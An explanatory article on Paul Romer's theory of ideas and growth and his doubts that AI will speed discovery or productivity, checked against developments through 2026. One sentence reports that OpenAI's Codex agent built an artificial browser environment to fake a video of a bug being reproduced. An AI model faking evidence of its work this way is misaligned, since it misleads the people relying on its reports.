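# Paul Romer on whether AI will speed up discovery and economic growth

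## Romer's theory of ideas and growth, 1986 to 2019

Paul Romer, born in 1955, is an American economist at Boston College and a former chief economist of the World Bank. He won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, shared with William Nordhaus, for his theory that economic growth comes from the discovery of ideas. Economists who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to speed up growth often draw on this theory, because AI could help to discover ideas. Romer himself doubts that current AI will do much for productivity growth, the yearly rise in output per hour worked.

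Romer began the work in the early 1980s as a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, according to the Lindau Nobel Mediatheque. Most economists then treated technology as something that came from outside the economy. The Stanford economist Charles Jones recalled in *New ideas about new ideas* (2018) that in the models graduate students learned, nothing in the economy, including taxes, schooling and research spending, could influence productivity growth.

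Romer's 1986 model treated knowledge as something the economy produces, but it assumed that knowledge and physical capital grew at the same rate, so a tax credit for buying equipment automatically produced more knowledge as well. He came to think that this was not quite right. The model that established his reputation, in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), separates the decision to buy machines from the decision to do research and starts from a distinction between objects and ideas.

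### Objects and ideas

Romer defines an idea as a recipe, a set of instructions for rearranging physical things into something more valuable. His favourite example is oral rehydration therapy, which he described in a 2007 interview with EconTalk podcast host Russell Roberts. Many children with diarrhoea die of dehydration. Neither plain water nor water with a little salt saves them, because their electrolytes go out of balance. If the water contains some sugar as well as salt, the child can live. The sugar, salt and water are objects, so what one child drinks no other child can have, but a million parents can follow the recipe on the same day without using it up.

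Economists call this kind of good nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use it at once without using it up. A tractor is rival, and so is a skill, though less obviously. Romer pointed out in 1990 that the ability to add belongs to a particular human body, and its owner cannot be in two places at once. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, whereas copying a design costs almost nothing compared with creating it.

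Markets have trouble pricing nonrival goods. Romer told Roberts that society should be willing to pay a fortune to whoever discovers oral rehydration therapy, but that the efficient price after the discovery is zero, because one more user costs nothing. A single price can both reward a wheat grower and determine who gets the wheat, but it can't do both for an idea. In the 1990 model, patents offer a compromise. A firm pays once for a design and recovers the money by selling the product for more than it costs to make. Rival inventors may not copy the product, but they may study the patent and learn from it. The inventor therefore captures only part of the idea's value to others, which is one reason Romer concluded that too little research gets done when it is left to the market.

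The same property allows growth to last. A warehouse with 100 workers gains a lot from its first forklift and very little from its fiftieth. Accumulating more objects brings diminishing returns like this, and Romer cited the Soviet Union as a country that tried it anyway. *Chad Jones on Paul Romer's Contribution to Growth Theory* (2015) illustrates how ideas differ from objects. One more computer makes one worker more productive, while the code for the first spreadsheet can do so for any number of workers.

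Romer made the point more exactly with the example of a firm that builds disk drives. If the firm doubles its factories and workers, it produces twice as much storage without paying engineers to design the drive again. If it also doubles the engineering hours and gets a drive that holds 50% more, it produces three times as much storage as it did originally, so doubling every input has more than doubled output. A design also survives the people who created it, while a person's skills do not, so the stock of ideas can keep growing even if the population does not.

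### The equation for new ideas

How fast does the stock grow? Romer's answer is an idea production function, an equation that gives the number of new ideas per year from research effort and the ideas already known:

dA/dt = δ × H_A × A

A is the stock of ideas, which Romer counts as designs for new kinds of equipment, and dA/dt is the number of new designs per year. H_A is the human capital employed in research, meaning the number of researchers weighted by their education and training. δ (delta) is research productivity, the number of new designs a unit of human capital yields per year for each design already in the stock.

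Dividing both sides by A shows that ideas grow at the rate δ × H_A. If that rate is 2% a year, an economy with 1,000 designs finds 20 new ones in a year. Once it has 2,000 designs, the same researchers find 40 a year because each has twice as much to build on, so the growth rate is still 2%. If the number of researchers doubles instead, the economy with 1,000 designs finds 40 a year, and ideas grow at 4% for as long as the extra researchers stay. Output grows at the same rate as ideas along the model's steady path, so it would double about every 18 years rather than every 35.

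This surprisingly large return on a one-off increase in staff depends on the last term in the equation, which makes each researcher's output rise in full proportion to A. Romer acknowledged this, writing that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". If each addition to knowledge helped researchers a little less than the one before, people would gradually leave research and growth would slow. In his view, whether this happens was an empirical question that the theory could not resolve, though he saw no sign of it in recent history.

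When the economist Tyler Cowen (2018) later asked Romer about evidence that progress now takes many more scientists than it used to, Romer conceded that his 1990 model had predicted "much too fast an acceleration" as the number of researchers grew. He thought Jones was right to add some form of diminishing returns, a revision that economists call semi-endogenous growth.

H_A matters most for the argument about AI because it stands for skilled people. Romer assumed that research uses only knowledge and human capital, so the equation leaves out unskilled labour and physical capital, including machines. As a result, a subsidy for machines and buildings has no effect on long-run growth in his model, while a subsidy for employing researchers raises it. He warned against reading too much into the effect being exactly zero, which follows from the particular formulas he chose.

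The equation, then, is not evidence that machines cannot do research. Romer said he left capital out largely for analytical convenience, and economists have since added machines to it. But convenience was not his only reason for emphasizing people. In *Post-Scarcity Prophet*, Bailey's interview with him from the early 2000s, he said that finding ideas such as new drugs takes "people's brains". In 2018 he told Cowen that his top recommendation for promoting innovation was to invest in people, since "humans that are well trained are the inputs into this discovery process." He had also proposed for years that governments pay graduate fellowships directly to science and engineering students, who could take the money to any university they liked.

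### Whether discoveries could run out

Research is of little use if there is nothing left to find. Romer argues that people underestimate the number of possible ideas because possibilities multiply rather than add up.

He likes to illustrate this with chemistry. There are about 100 elements, and a mixture either contains a given element or does not, so there are 2^100 possible mixtures, or roughly 10^30, the figure he gave Bailey. The universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old, so a laboratory that had tested one mixture every second since the big bang would have covered less than a trillionth of them. Varying the proportions, temperature or pressure would add even more possibilities.

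Some of his other versions are less reliable. In *Compound Rates of Growth*, an essay for Econlib's encyclopedia, he put the number of four-element recipes at 330 billion and estimated that laboratories testing 1,000 a day would need nearly a million years to try them all. But he counted each set of four elements 24 times, once for each order in which they can be listed. Without the repeats, the testing would take a little under 40,000 years. His point still holds, because that is far longer than people have been doing chemistry.

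The arithmetic doesn't show what share of these mixtures are worth having. Bailey raised this point, and Romer agreed that dead ends far outnumber useful discoveries. He thinks the search for useful ideas is what limits growth, so he gives great weight to the institutions that direct it: markets that cut off losing projects, and universities that compete with one another. He calls such institutions meta-ideas, meaning ideas about how to produce and spread other ideas. His examples in *The Deep Structure of Economic Growth* (2016) include the practically minded American universities that grew out of the Morrill Act of 1862 and the federal research grants that followed the Second World War. He expected people to invent more meta-ideas, and thought a better system for producing ideas might raise the growth rate "by a little bit".

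### The claim that growth has sped up

Romer also holds that growth at the technological frontier, meaning in the most advanced economies of each period, has become faster over the centuries. He set out his evidence in a blog post, *Speeding-up and Missed Opportunities* (2015), which begins with a simple calculation. If income per person had grown by 2% a year for a thousand years to reach $40,000 in the year 2000, it would have been $0.0001 in the year 1000, in today's purchasing power. Nobody could have lived on that, so growth must have been much slower than 2% for most of the millennium. If growth had been faster in the past than now, the starting income would have been even lower.

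The historical estimates support this. Romer used the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures for the area that the United States and 12 western European countries now occupy. Income per person there is about 64 times what it was in the year 1000, an average increase of about 0.4% a year. Romer and Jones had earlier included accelerating growth in a list of basic facts about growth. Equitable Growth published an extract of the list under the title *The New Kaldor Economic Growth Facts*.

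This is strong evidence about the last thousand years but much weaker evidence about the last hundred. A single large jump around the industrial revolution, followed by steady growth, would also pass the $0.0001 test. By Romer's figures, American income per person grew about 2.1% a year over the twentieth century and 2.3% a year in its second half, only a small acceleration. Romer acknowledged that the economist Robert Gordon had looked at the same record and concluded that future progress would be slower. He wrote that reasonable people could differ about the future, but he saw grounds for optimism.

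He attributes the speeding up to more people looking for ideas. A larger population finds more ideas, everyone can use them, and the better technology supports a larger population. He also credits the institutions of science and the market, neither of which existed in the Middle Ages. In the 2007 Roberts interview, he said that a constant percentage rate of growth takes more discoveries every year, and he gave rough numbers. Researchers who found five things a century ago might need to find ten now, and accumulated knowledge alone would get them only to six or seven. The rest had come from putting more people to work on discovery and training them for longer. He had therefore moved away from the strict proportionality of his 1990 equation well before he conceded the point to Cowen.

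### What he said about technology and AI before chatbots

Romer hardly mentioned AI in what he published in these years. No post title up to 2019 in his blog's archive mentions it, although one from 2019 concerns a tax on targeted digital advertising. The first title to mention AI is from 2023.

Romer came closest to previewing his later views in a conversation with Cowen recorded in November 2018. Cowen asked whether the internet should have raised growth more than it had. Romer said he would have expected it to, and called the situation "a bit of a puzzle" because people felt that there was too much technological change to manage, yet growth was disappointing. He suggested that the effect on output might take another 10 or 20 years to show, as it had with electricity, or that the statistics might be missing some of the benefits. He accepted the idea of a general-purpose technology, one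 that sets off a long run of complementary inventions, but wondered whether anyone could recognise one while it was unfolding. So he already knew, before the AI boom, that an impressive technology can take decades to show up in the growth figures, or may never show up in them.

He was firmer about who decides where technology goes. Just after the announcement of his prize, Adam Smith of the Nobel organisation telephoned him and asked what his work teaches. Romer answered "that what happens with technology is under our control", according to the transcript on the Nobel website's page *Paul M. Romer*. (The website dates the call to October 2019, but Smith congratulated him on the 2018 prize and looked forward to seeing him at the ceremony that December.) Romer thought people could use research funding, patents and open access to universities to steer technology in a direction they cared about,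 and even make it advance faster, though they tend to treat it as something that happens to them, like the weather. He was also relaxed about which country made a discovery first. He said that if a drug might keep his mind sharp in 20 or 30 years, he did not care whether someone discovered it in the United States or elsewhere.

Romer was speaking of technology in general and did not mention AI. Around then he was thinking mostly about energy. In a blog post about his *Nobel Lecture* (2019), he marvelled at how far American companies and government agencies had cut the cost of extracting fossil fuels, and wished they had aimed the same effort at something else. He favoured a carbon tax that rises over time, mainly because inventors who expected high future taxes would change what they work on. He wrote that more money for research was not necessary and that "all we have to do is spend differently."

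## His case against the AI boom, 2023 and 2024

A December 2018 interview with Romer, published in The Star as *Why this year's Economics Nobel winner fears the China trade war* (2018) and also in the NZ Herald, presented him as enthusiastic about AI's potential. He worried mainly that the United States and China would fight over breakthroughs that could benefit everyone. But within months of OpenAI releasing its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, he was arguing in public that people expected far too much of it.

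Romer's doubts about AI and the people selling it did not extend to discovery itself. Carroll Capital's 2024 profile, *Paul Romer*, quotes him telling a conference two years earlier that it is "not even remotely possible that we've run out of new things to discover."

### Growth from earlier digital technology

Romer made his most direct claim about growth to the South China Morning Post. He said that digital technology had never brought an era of "much more rapid productivity growth", and he doubted that it would do so this time. Stern Strategy Group, the agency that arranges his talks, quotes the remark without a date on its promotional page *The AI Bubble*. The agency last edited the page in February 2025, so he made the remark by then.

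The long-run figures mostly support him. The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey wrote in *AI alone cannot solve the productivity puzzle* (2025) that output per worker in advanced economies grew by roughly 2% a year in the 1990s and 0.8% in the past decade, even though computers kept getting faster. At the slower rate, output per worker takes 87 years to double instead of 35.

The late 1990s are the exception. American output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year then and in the early 2000s before slowing, as Frey noted in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), an essay from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, estimates that broadband internet added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s. That looks high for broadband, which few American homes had before 2000, but computers and networks together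 may well have had an effect of that size. An extra point a year for ten years makes an economy about 10% larger. So Romer is right if he meant that digital technology hasn't brought a lasting increase in growth, but wrong if he meant that it has never sped growth up.

He had explained his view of that boom in CIO Insight's *Expert Voice* (2003). He accepted that computers were raising productivity, but as part of a process that had gone on for decades and was probably no faster in the late 1990s than before. In his view, commentators had mistaken a temporary boom for a permanent change. He also thought that companies gain little from new technology if they keep working in the same way. Wal-Mart had raised its productivity by combining computerised stock-keeping with changes in how it distributed goods and filled shelves. Starbucks had saved work without computers by redesigning its three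 cup sizes to take the same lid. The American economy was then worth about $10 trillion a year, so a 1% rise in productivity meant finding $100 billion of such improvements.

If companies need years to reorganise around a new technology, AI is unlikely to cause a sudden jump in growth. But poor growth in the early years is then also weak evidence about later growth, as Romer himself had suggested to Cowen about the internet. Expecting AI to disappoint because earlier digital technology did also assumes that the two are alike. Spreadsheets and websites helped people to use and spread ideas, and a machine that could find ideas might affect growth quite differently. Most of Romer's other arguments from these years are reasons to doubt that AI would be able to find ideas.

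### Early progress and rare cases

He gave these reasons at greatest length in MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Hype and Skepticism*, a podcast episode from 14 May 2024. The hosts were Sam Ransbotham, a colleague at Boston College, and Shervin Khodabandeh of the consulting firm BCG. Romer told them that forecasters repeatedly see a technology improve very fast at first, project that rate forward, and fail to anticipate how soon each further gain will take extra effort.

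Self-driving cars were his main example. They progressed rapidly at first, but then developers ran into a few rare situations that were difficult to anticipate and very hard to solve. Romer had already made this comparison in a Fortune article of 28 June 2023, *True believers, profiteers, and curious creators*, which he wrote with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, Dirk Bergemann and Steven Tian of Yale. They called the slowdown "the revenge of Zeno's paradox", after the ancient puzzle about a traveller who keeps covering half the remaining distance and never arrives.

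An invented example shows how far off a forecast can be. Suppose a car can handle 90% of situations after one year of work, and each later year halves the remaining failures. Anyone who extends the first year's pace will expect a finished car about six weeks later. But after another year the car will still fail in one situation in 20, and getting down to one in 10,000 will take about ten years.

How much this matters depends on how much harm a failure does. A car that fails once in 10,000 situations is still dangerous, but a transcript with one wrong word in 10,000 is excellent. Research can tolerate much higher failure rates than either when testing is cheap, because one useful drug can make up for many failed candidates. Romer's argument is therefore strongest for work where a single mistake can kill, and weaker for some of the work that matters most to discovery. It also doesn't establish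 when the slowdown will begin, which could be after the machine already outperforms people.

Khodabandeh and Ransbotham disagreed with him about self-driving cars. Khodabandeh expected them to cause far fewer deaths than human drivers within five or ten years. Ransbotham said perfection was the wrong standard, because human drivers had killed 43,000 people in the United States the year before. He also thought self-driving long-haul lorries might succeed well before cars on narrow Boston streets. Romer cited Apple's decision to cancel its car project, though that shows only that one company no longer expected to make money from it. He added that voters "are not going to accept machines that kill people", even if the machines are safer on average, just as they insist that flying be much safer than taking a bus.

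That last point may be true, but it is a different argument, because if voters keep a safe car off the road, engineers have already solved enough of the rare cases. And most office and laboratory work would never face that kind of public veto.

### A human in the loop

Romer concluded that most jobs would continue to need a human in the loop, meaning a person who guides or corrects the machine as part of the job. He thought the work would not get finished otherwise. This was a practical prediction, whereas people often favour the arrangement for ethical reasons or because they want someone to supervise.

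Khodabandeh objected that machines were taking over human abilities faster and faster. He said computer vision had taken perhaps ten years to overtake people, while AI had learned to summarise books and create images in only a year or two. He asked whether, in another three, five or ten years, AI would do much more of what only humans used to do. Romer took him to mean that the machines would need nobody. Khodabandeh clarified that he agreed there would always be a human in the loop, but he expected to need "a lot less of a human", which would free that person for other things.

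Khodabandeh's point matters more for productivity. Romer's own example was Whisper, an AI system that turns recordings into text. He used it and found it pretty good, though he still had to correct its mistakes. If typing up an interview takes four hours and correcting a machine's version takes half an hour, a person who still makes the corrections can get through eight times as many interviews. The gain would be small if checking took nearly as long as typing, or if transcription were a small part of the job. A journalist who spends a tenth of the week on it would save less than 9% of the week. The gain therefore depends on how much human time the task still takes and what else the job involves, and Romer didn't estimate either.

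Romer expected more from technology that extends what people can do. He told his students that the real revolution was visible in the war in Ukraine, where sensors and devices let people do things that had never been possible. One person at a screen can work with data from many sensors, and software turns that person's choices into action in the world. He noted that the US Marines had decided the tank was obsolete and were considering electric motorcycles and portable missiles.

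These examples are good evidence that warfare is changing, but they reveal little about output per hour in a hospital or an office, where most people in rich countries work. The contrast with AI is also imprecise, because the software that interprets a camera's images is often AI itself.

### Whether AI can write software

When Ransbotham asked for the biggest misconception people have about AI, Romer replied, "The idea that AI can write software." He had taught himself the programming language Python in 2018, and his first course at Boston College was a coding class.

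Romer made his fullest case in a 2023 blog post, *If your AI is so great at coding, why is your software so buggy?* A bug at OpenAI had shown some ChatGPT customers other people's names, addresses and partial card details. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, blamed a piece of open-source software. Romer asked why OpenAI had not used its own AI to find the fault beforehand, or to write a correct replacement.

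He then described Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology. GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that sold it, warned users that Copilot did not test the code it suggested, so the code might not work or even make sense. Romer rated it below a high school student who can look things up in a programming language's documentation. He compared it to "an overeager golden retriever" that fetches fragments of code instead of sticks. The comparison implied that Copilot could not be expected to read a long program and notice that what it does differs from what it is supposed to do.

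This was a reasonable test of the claims people were making in 2023, because OpenAI had good reason to use a good bug-finder if it had one, but it was a poor basis for a general claim about AI. One of the weaknesses he listed, that Copilot never tested its suggestions, was specific to that product, and developers could build systems that run their code and correct it. The comparison with a dog suggests that a lack of understanding is a deeper limit, but Romer gave no separate argument that this limit was permanent. Bole reported in *Cracking the Code* (2026) that by June 2026 Romer was describing coding as "very powerful, and very dangerous, partly because of AI-generated tools".

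### Whether AI can make discoveries

The Fortune article comes closer to the question of discovery than anything Romer said alone in these years, but he co-wrote it, so readers can't tell which passages are his. Most of it sorts commentators into five groups: euphoric true believers, commercial profiteers, curious creators, alarmist activists and "global governistas", who want international rules. The co-authors thought these groups' opinions revealed more about the people who held them than about the technology.

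They called this "a uniquely promising time for A.I. development" and said that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could summarise knowledge and search it very efficiently. But they suspected that AI would be less useful for the "bold inferential leaps" of scientists and entrepreneurs, because it cannot reproduce the emotion, empathy and inspiration that drive human creativity.

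The last step is weak and hard to reconcile with Romer's theory. If an idea is a recipe, its value depends on whether it works. Oral rehydration therapy would save the same children if a machine with no feelings had found it. Many valuable ideas are also small improvements, like the redesigned Starbucks lid, rather than bold leaps, and efficient search could plausibly find more of them. The co-authors asserted that machines cannot find good recipes without human feelings, but did not show it.

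They also made a proposal about regulation that drew on American aviation, where one agency writes the safety rules and another establishes the facts after an accident. Writing rules requires compromise, which fact-finders should avoid. They thought official fact-finding could matter at least as much as rules for AI, since AI may spread unreliable information through complex systems.

### Scarce data and the bubble

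On 29 May 2024, two weeks after the podcast, Romer told Bloomberg TV at a UBS investment conference in Hong Kong that AI had improved because companies had used more computing power and data (Bloomberg's report, carried by The Star as *Nobel laureate Romer says AI hype risks repeat of crypto bubble*). He said computing power is easy to add because it is "just more machines, more chips." But he predicted that companies would run out of data, and Business Insider's *AI mania is just 'typical bubble hype' like the crypto craze* (2024) quotes him as saying that "things are going to slow down a lot."

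The reasoning rests on diminishing returns, as when a warehouse gains very little from its fiftieth forklift. LLMs learn from text that people have written, and companies cannot manufacture another internet's worth of it. If they keep adding chips without adding text, each additional chip should contribute less.

That follows only if nothing else improves. The Fortune article had credited recent progress to data, computing hardware, and better models and algorithms. Romer's argument in Hong Kong covered only data and hardware. A better algorithm can learn more from the same text, and developers can also train systems on material that machines generate, or on problems whose answers a computer can check. Such an algorithm is an idea in Romer's sense, and a shortage of data gives people a strong reason to look for one, just as he expected a carbon tax to redirect inventors. Romer identified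 a real constraint on data, but he did not explain why inventors would fail to get around it.

He also compared the excitement about AI to the craze for cryptocurrencies. Only a couple of years earlier, he said, there had been a "solid consensus" that cryptocurrencies would change everything. The consensus then vanished, and nobody asked why people had been so confident. The comparison is a good reason to distrust confidence as evidence, but it can't show that AI will fail too. Many people were also confident about railways, which did transform economies.

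Romer predicted that within two years people would say "it really was a bubble, we overestimated where it was going." This meant both that investors had overvalued AI and that the technology would fall short of what people expected in 2024. The first could be true without the second. In the 2003 interview, he had treated the internet boom as a speculative bubble while maintaining that computers would go on raising productivity for years. So a fall in AI share prices by May 2026 would have supported only the claim about investors.

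### The uses he endorses

Besides transcription, Romer saw a future for self-driving tractors, which John Deere was developing. According to Stern Strategy Group, his example was a group of tractors that follow a lead tractor driven by a farmer. This fits his argument about rare cases, because a field has far fewer surprises than a city street.

He was most hopeful about education. He told the podcast hosts that he gave some weight to the optimism of Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, an online teaching service, and he thought the language app Duolingo had "kind of delivered". But he wanted better evidence. The successes so far seemed to help people who were already good at learning, and he wanted to know what AI could do for the bottom half of the class. He suggested that educators take the task as seriously as the military takes new weapons, since an army that relies on hype will fail.

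In Romer's theory, trained people produce ideas, so even modest AI could raise growth by improving teaching. The benefits would arrive slowly, as students grew up and started work. But he also worried that some uses of AI would leave people with jobs that teach them less. He said a typical society may produce about as much skill through work as through school, because people learn less in a year on the job but far more of them are working. He saw something similar in his own classes, where students asked ChatGPT one question at a time about Python and never read the documentation that would have shown them the bigger picture.

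Khodabandeh asked whether governments should put some uses of AI off limits. Romer preferred to start with measures such as subsidies for manufacturing jobs, perhaps paid for by a tax on machines. He blamed the United States for sharing the gains from earlier technology too narrowly. He admitted that in the 1980s, when he considered himself the most optimistic economist he knew, he had not foreseen how much inequality could result. He was not ready to slow innovation, but said he would readily do so if the alternative were losing democracy and the rule of law. He was unsure whether slowing discovery was feasible.

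## What he has said since 2025, and how his predictions have fared

Since 2025 Romer has become less worried that AI will achieve too little and more worried that it will damage the exchange of ideas that discovery depends on. He made this argument in August 2025 in a lecture called "Digital Authenticity and the Future of Truth" at the Lindau Nobel meeting in Germany. He called current chatbots "a disaster" and added, "We should have strangled them in the crib", as Lemm reported in *Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

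He was thinking partly of his own work. Companies such as Google and OpenAI collect what scientists write and blend it with other text, and their chatbots give readers a version of what Romer thought about innovation. That version may be accurate, but readers who see only the chatbot's answer can't tell.

According to Lemm's *Rethinking Governance in the Modern Economy* (2025), Romer told the meeting that a new idea's value is proportional to the number of people who can use it, which depends on whom people can reach and trust. A garbled recipe for oral rehydration therapy that calls for too much salt could kill a child, and parents who have come across garbled recipes may ignore a correct one. Romer has not estimated how much this reduces growth.

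He also told the Lindau audience that for most of his career he had wanted companies to drive innovation, which he now considers "a catastrophic mistake". In his view, the first companies to dominate digital markets used their monopoly profits to take over other markets and influence politics. He wants governments, universities and open-source projects to do more to shape technology. This is a bigger change than any he has announced in his views on AI, although his 1990 model already implied that markets do too little research.

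### Digital signatures

Romer's remedy is the digital signature, a cryptographic mark that shows who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since. Carroll Capital reported that Romer himself was impersonated on X in 2023 by someone who used a slightly altered account name and invited his followers to invest in a dubious cryptocurrency fund. His research centre at Boston College is now developing software that would let anyone sign files and check other people's signatures.

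The author's software generates two linked numbers, a secret key and a public key. The author can share the public key with anyone because nobody can feasibly work out the secret key from it. To sign a file, the software calculates a third number, the signature, from the file's contents and the secret key. The author sends the signature with the file. The recipient's software checks whether the file, the signature and the public key satisfy an equation. If they do, someone with the secret key signed exactly that file.

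The check fails if even a single bit, one of the ones and zeros that computers use to store text, changes in a signed essay. Changing "2% growth" to "3% growth" is enough, since the characters 2 and 3 differ by one bit in the usual encoding. Recipients also need the right public key, since an impostor could publish one under Romer's name. He posted his on both his website and GitHub so that a forger would have to tamper with two independent sites.

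Signatures work well against forged messages but help less with chatbots, because a chatbot's paraphrase of Romer has no signature to check. Readers of a paraphrase benefit only if they go back to the original. A signature also doesn't show that a statement is true. For that, Romer relies on readers to trust people who have been reliable before.

Some of his students objected that whistleblowers need to stay anonymous. He replied that nobody would trust someone who insisted on meeting in a gorilla mask. But a newspaper could check a whistleblower's story and sign it in the whistleblower's place, which would meet part of the objection.

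### His distrust of AI companies

Romer argued in a January 2025 blog post, *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, that AI companies have good reason to lie. OpenAI had announced that its o3 model could solve 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test from the research group Epoch AI. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to its problems and solutions.

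Romer argued that scientists caught lying lose their careers, but that a technology company may need to keep up a lie only until it dominates the market, because by then its customers have nowhere else to go. He predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently.

Epoch did test o3 after its release that April, and the model solved about 10% of the problems. OpenAI had tested an earlier version, probably with more computing power, so the lower score doesn't prove that the company lied. Romer was wrong about the independent test but had good reason to doubt the 25%. His argument about lying also depends on one company winning the market, and in late 2026 OpenAI still had strong competitors in Anthropic and Google.

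### Software and self-driving cars

Romer's 2024 claim that AI cannot write software is now plainly wrong. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, including Google DeepMind, whose figures Decrypt reported in October 2026. But people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of DeepMind's code changes. That supports Romer's prediction that most work would keep a human in the loop, but it is equally consistent with Khodabandeh's reply that the work would need much less from the human, because the percentage doesn't measure how long the steering takes.

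In 2023 he asked why software is so buggy if AI is so good at coding, and that question has held up better. Luu finds in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that good quality takes less effort than ever, yet software seems worse than ever. Luu uses AI coding agents heavily and once caught OpenAI's Codex building an artificial browser environment to fake a video of a bug being reproduced.

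The amount of code can also cause trouble. GitHub's managers blamed its poor reliability on a 3.5-fold increase in load. Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, linked the increase to AI but noted that GitHub might have caused the reliability problems itself.

Romer now talks about coding differently. In June 2026 he told Bole that it was becoming powerful and dangerous, then added that "we have to run fast to stay ahead of it." He did not withdraw his earlier claim, and the two statements don't strictly conflict, since tools that write faulty code can be dangerous. But it is hard to see how tools that could not write software would make coding more powerful.

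Self-driving cars have also progressed further than he expected. By spring 2025 Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, was selling more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in American cities. A team led by Waymo's Kristofer Kusano compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found about 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. These are the company's own figures. Its taxis still made a tiny share of American car journeys, but the service was no longer the "bust" that Romer described to MIT Sloan Management Review.

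The history of Cruise, a Waymo competitor that General Motors owned, fits his argument better. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her as it pulled over. This was the kind of rare case Romer had in mind. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later stopped funding its robotaxis. But Waymo kept expanding, so the accident did not turn the public against all self-driving cars.

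### The data limit and the bubble

Romer had a point about data. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), describe diminishing returns as developers move from Wikipedia and scientific articles to social media posts, which contain less information per word. But Romer had also predicted that progress would slow, and it did not. By September 2026 the best models solved 94% of FrontierMath, up from the 2% he had cited, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

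Much of the improvement came from training models on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as solving mathematics problems with known answers or writing programs that must pass certain tests. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. If a model solves a problem in five attempts out of 100, it can learn from those five, then move on to harder problems as its success rate rises.

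This eases the shortage of text because nobody has to write out the solutions. A model can make thousands of attempts at a three-line problem, so more chips help even when there is little new text. The method works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. It is much harder to apply to a business plan or a historical argument, where Romer's limit may still matter.

He had also told Bloomberg TV, in remarks that The Star republished, that within two years people would look back on AI as a bubble and think they had overestimated its progress. He was wrong about progress by his deadline of May 2026. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI.

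It is still unclear whether investors have paid too much. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its recent sales projected over a full year) grew from about $3.4 billion in mid-2024 to about $50 billion in November 2026. Cryptocurrencies never had paying customers on that scale. But Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue had barely changed in two months. The Next Web reported that the company had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $10 billion.

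Reuters reported in November 2026 that the Bank of England had warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the financial system. The Bank thought AI companies' financing had become so circular and opaque that trouble at one could spread to others. It also considered share prices high despite recent falls. The warning supports Romer's concern about investors, but it describes the risk of a crash, and he had expected one to have already happened by his deadline.

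### Productivity growth so far

None of this shows whether Romer is right about growth, because AI can become far more capable without raising output per hour across the economy. Chad Syverson, a University of Chicago economist, examined US output per hour in an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. It has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from about 1.5% in the 2010s. If the faster rate lasts for ten years, output per hour will end up about 7% higher than it would have been. That would be a substantial gain, but growth was faster from 1995 to 2004, at nearly 3% a year.

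Romer doubted that AI would bring "much more rapid" productivity growth. He gave no number, but growth is still slower than it was in the late 1990s, so it hardly counts as a new era.

It is also unclear how much of the increase is due to AI. The acceleration began before ChatGPT came out, when investment in AI was small, and Syverson notes that Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses more often. Growth has tended to speed up more in industries that use more AI, but the pattern is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, because it uses little AI but has had much faster growth. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles, though Syverson warns against dropping an industry because it doesn't fit.

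Baily and colleagues collected survey figures that give a rough idea of how much AI could have contributed. In late 2025, half of American workers had used AI at work, but only 13% used it every day. If AI had made those daily users 10% more productive, total output would be about 1.3% higher. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT's release, that is roughly 0.4 percentage points a year, a little over half of the acceleration. Nobody has measured the effect on all daily users, so AI's true share could be much smaller or larger.

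Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, is more confident. He estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average for the previous decade, and concluded that AI's benefits were starting to arrive, as Ma reported in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (2026). He pointed to new figures that cut the estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 while output kept growing. But American employers have about 160 million people on their payrolls, so that revision alone adds only about a quarter of a point to productivity growth. Brynjolfsson said it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo saw no sign of AI in the economic data.

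Brynjolfsson and Syverson both use the idea of a productivity J-curve. When a company pays staff to reorganise its work around AI, the statistics include the cost but don't count the better organisation as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, when the company benefits from the uncounted investment. Syverson and his co-authors found that the first phase can last more than a decade with other technologies. This delay makes Romer's claim hard to test, because slow growth now can't prove him right, and it also lets optimists explain away disappointing figures for years.

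Baily and colleagues expect a noticeable increase in growth, partly because AI may make research more efficient. They call their evidence suggestive. Patents related to AI have stayed about 50% above their earlier level since 2019, and each quarter about 60 listed companies mention AI in connection with research. The patents rose before ChatGPT existed, and neither figure measures how many useful discoveries researchers made.

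One of their cautions directly supports Romer. Older digital technologies have contributed to recent growth, but their effect may be fading. If it is, AI would have to make up for the loss before it could raise growth.

### Mathematics and the flood of papers

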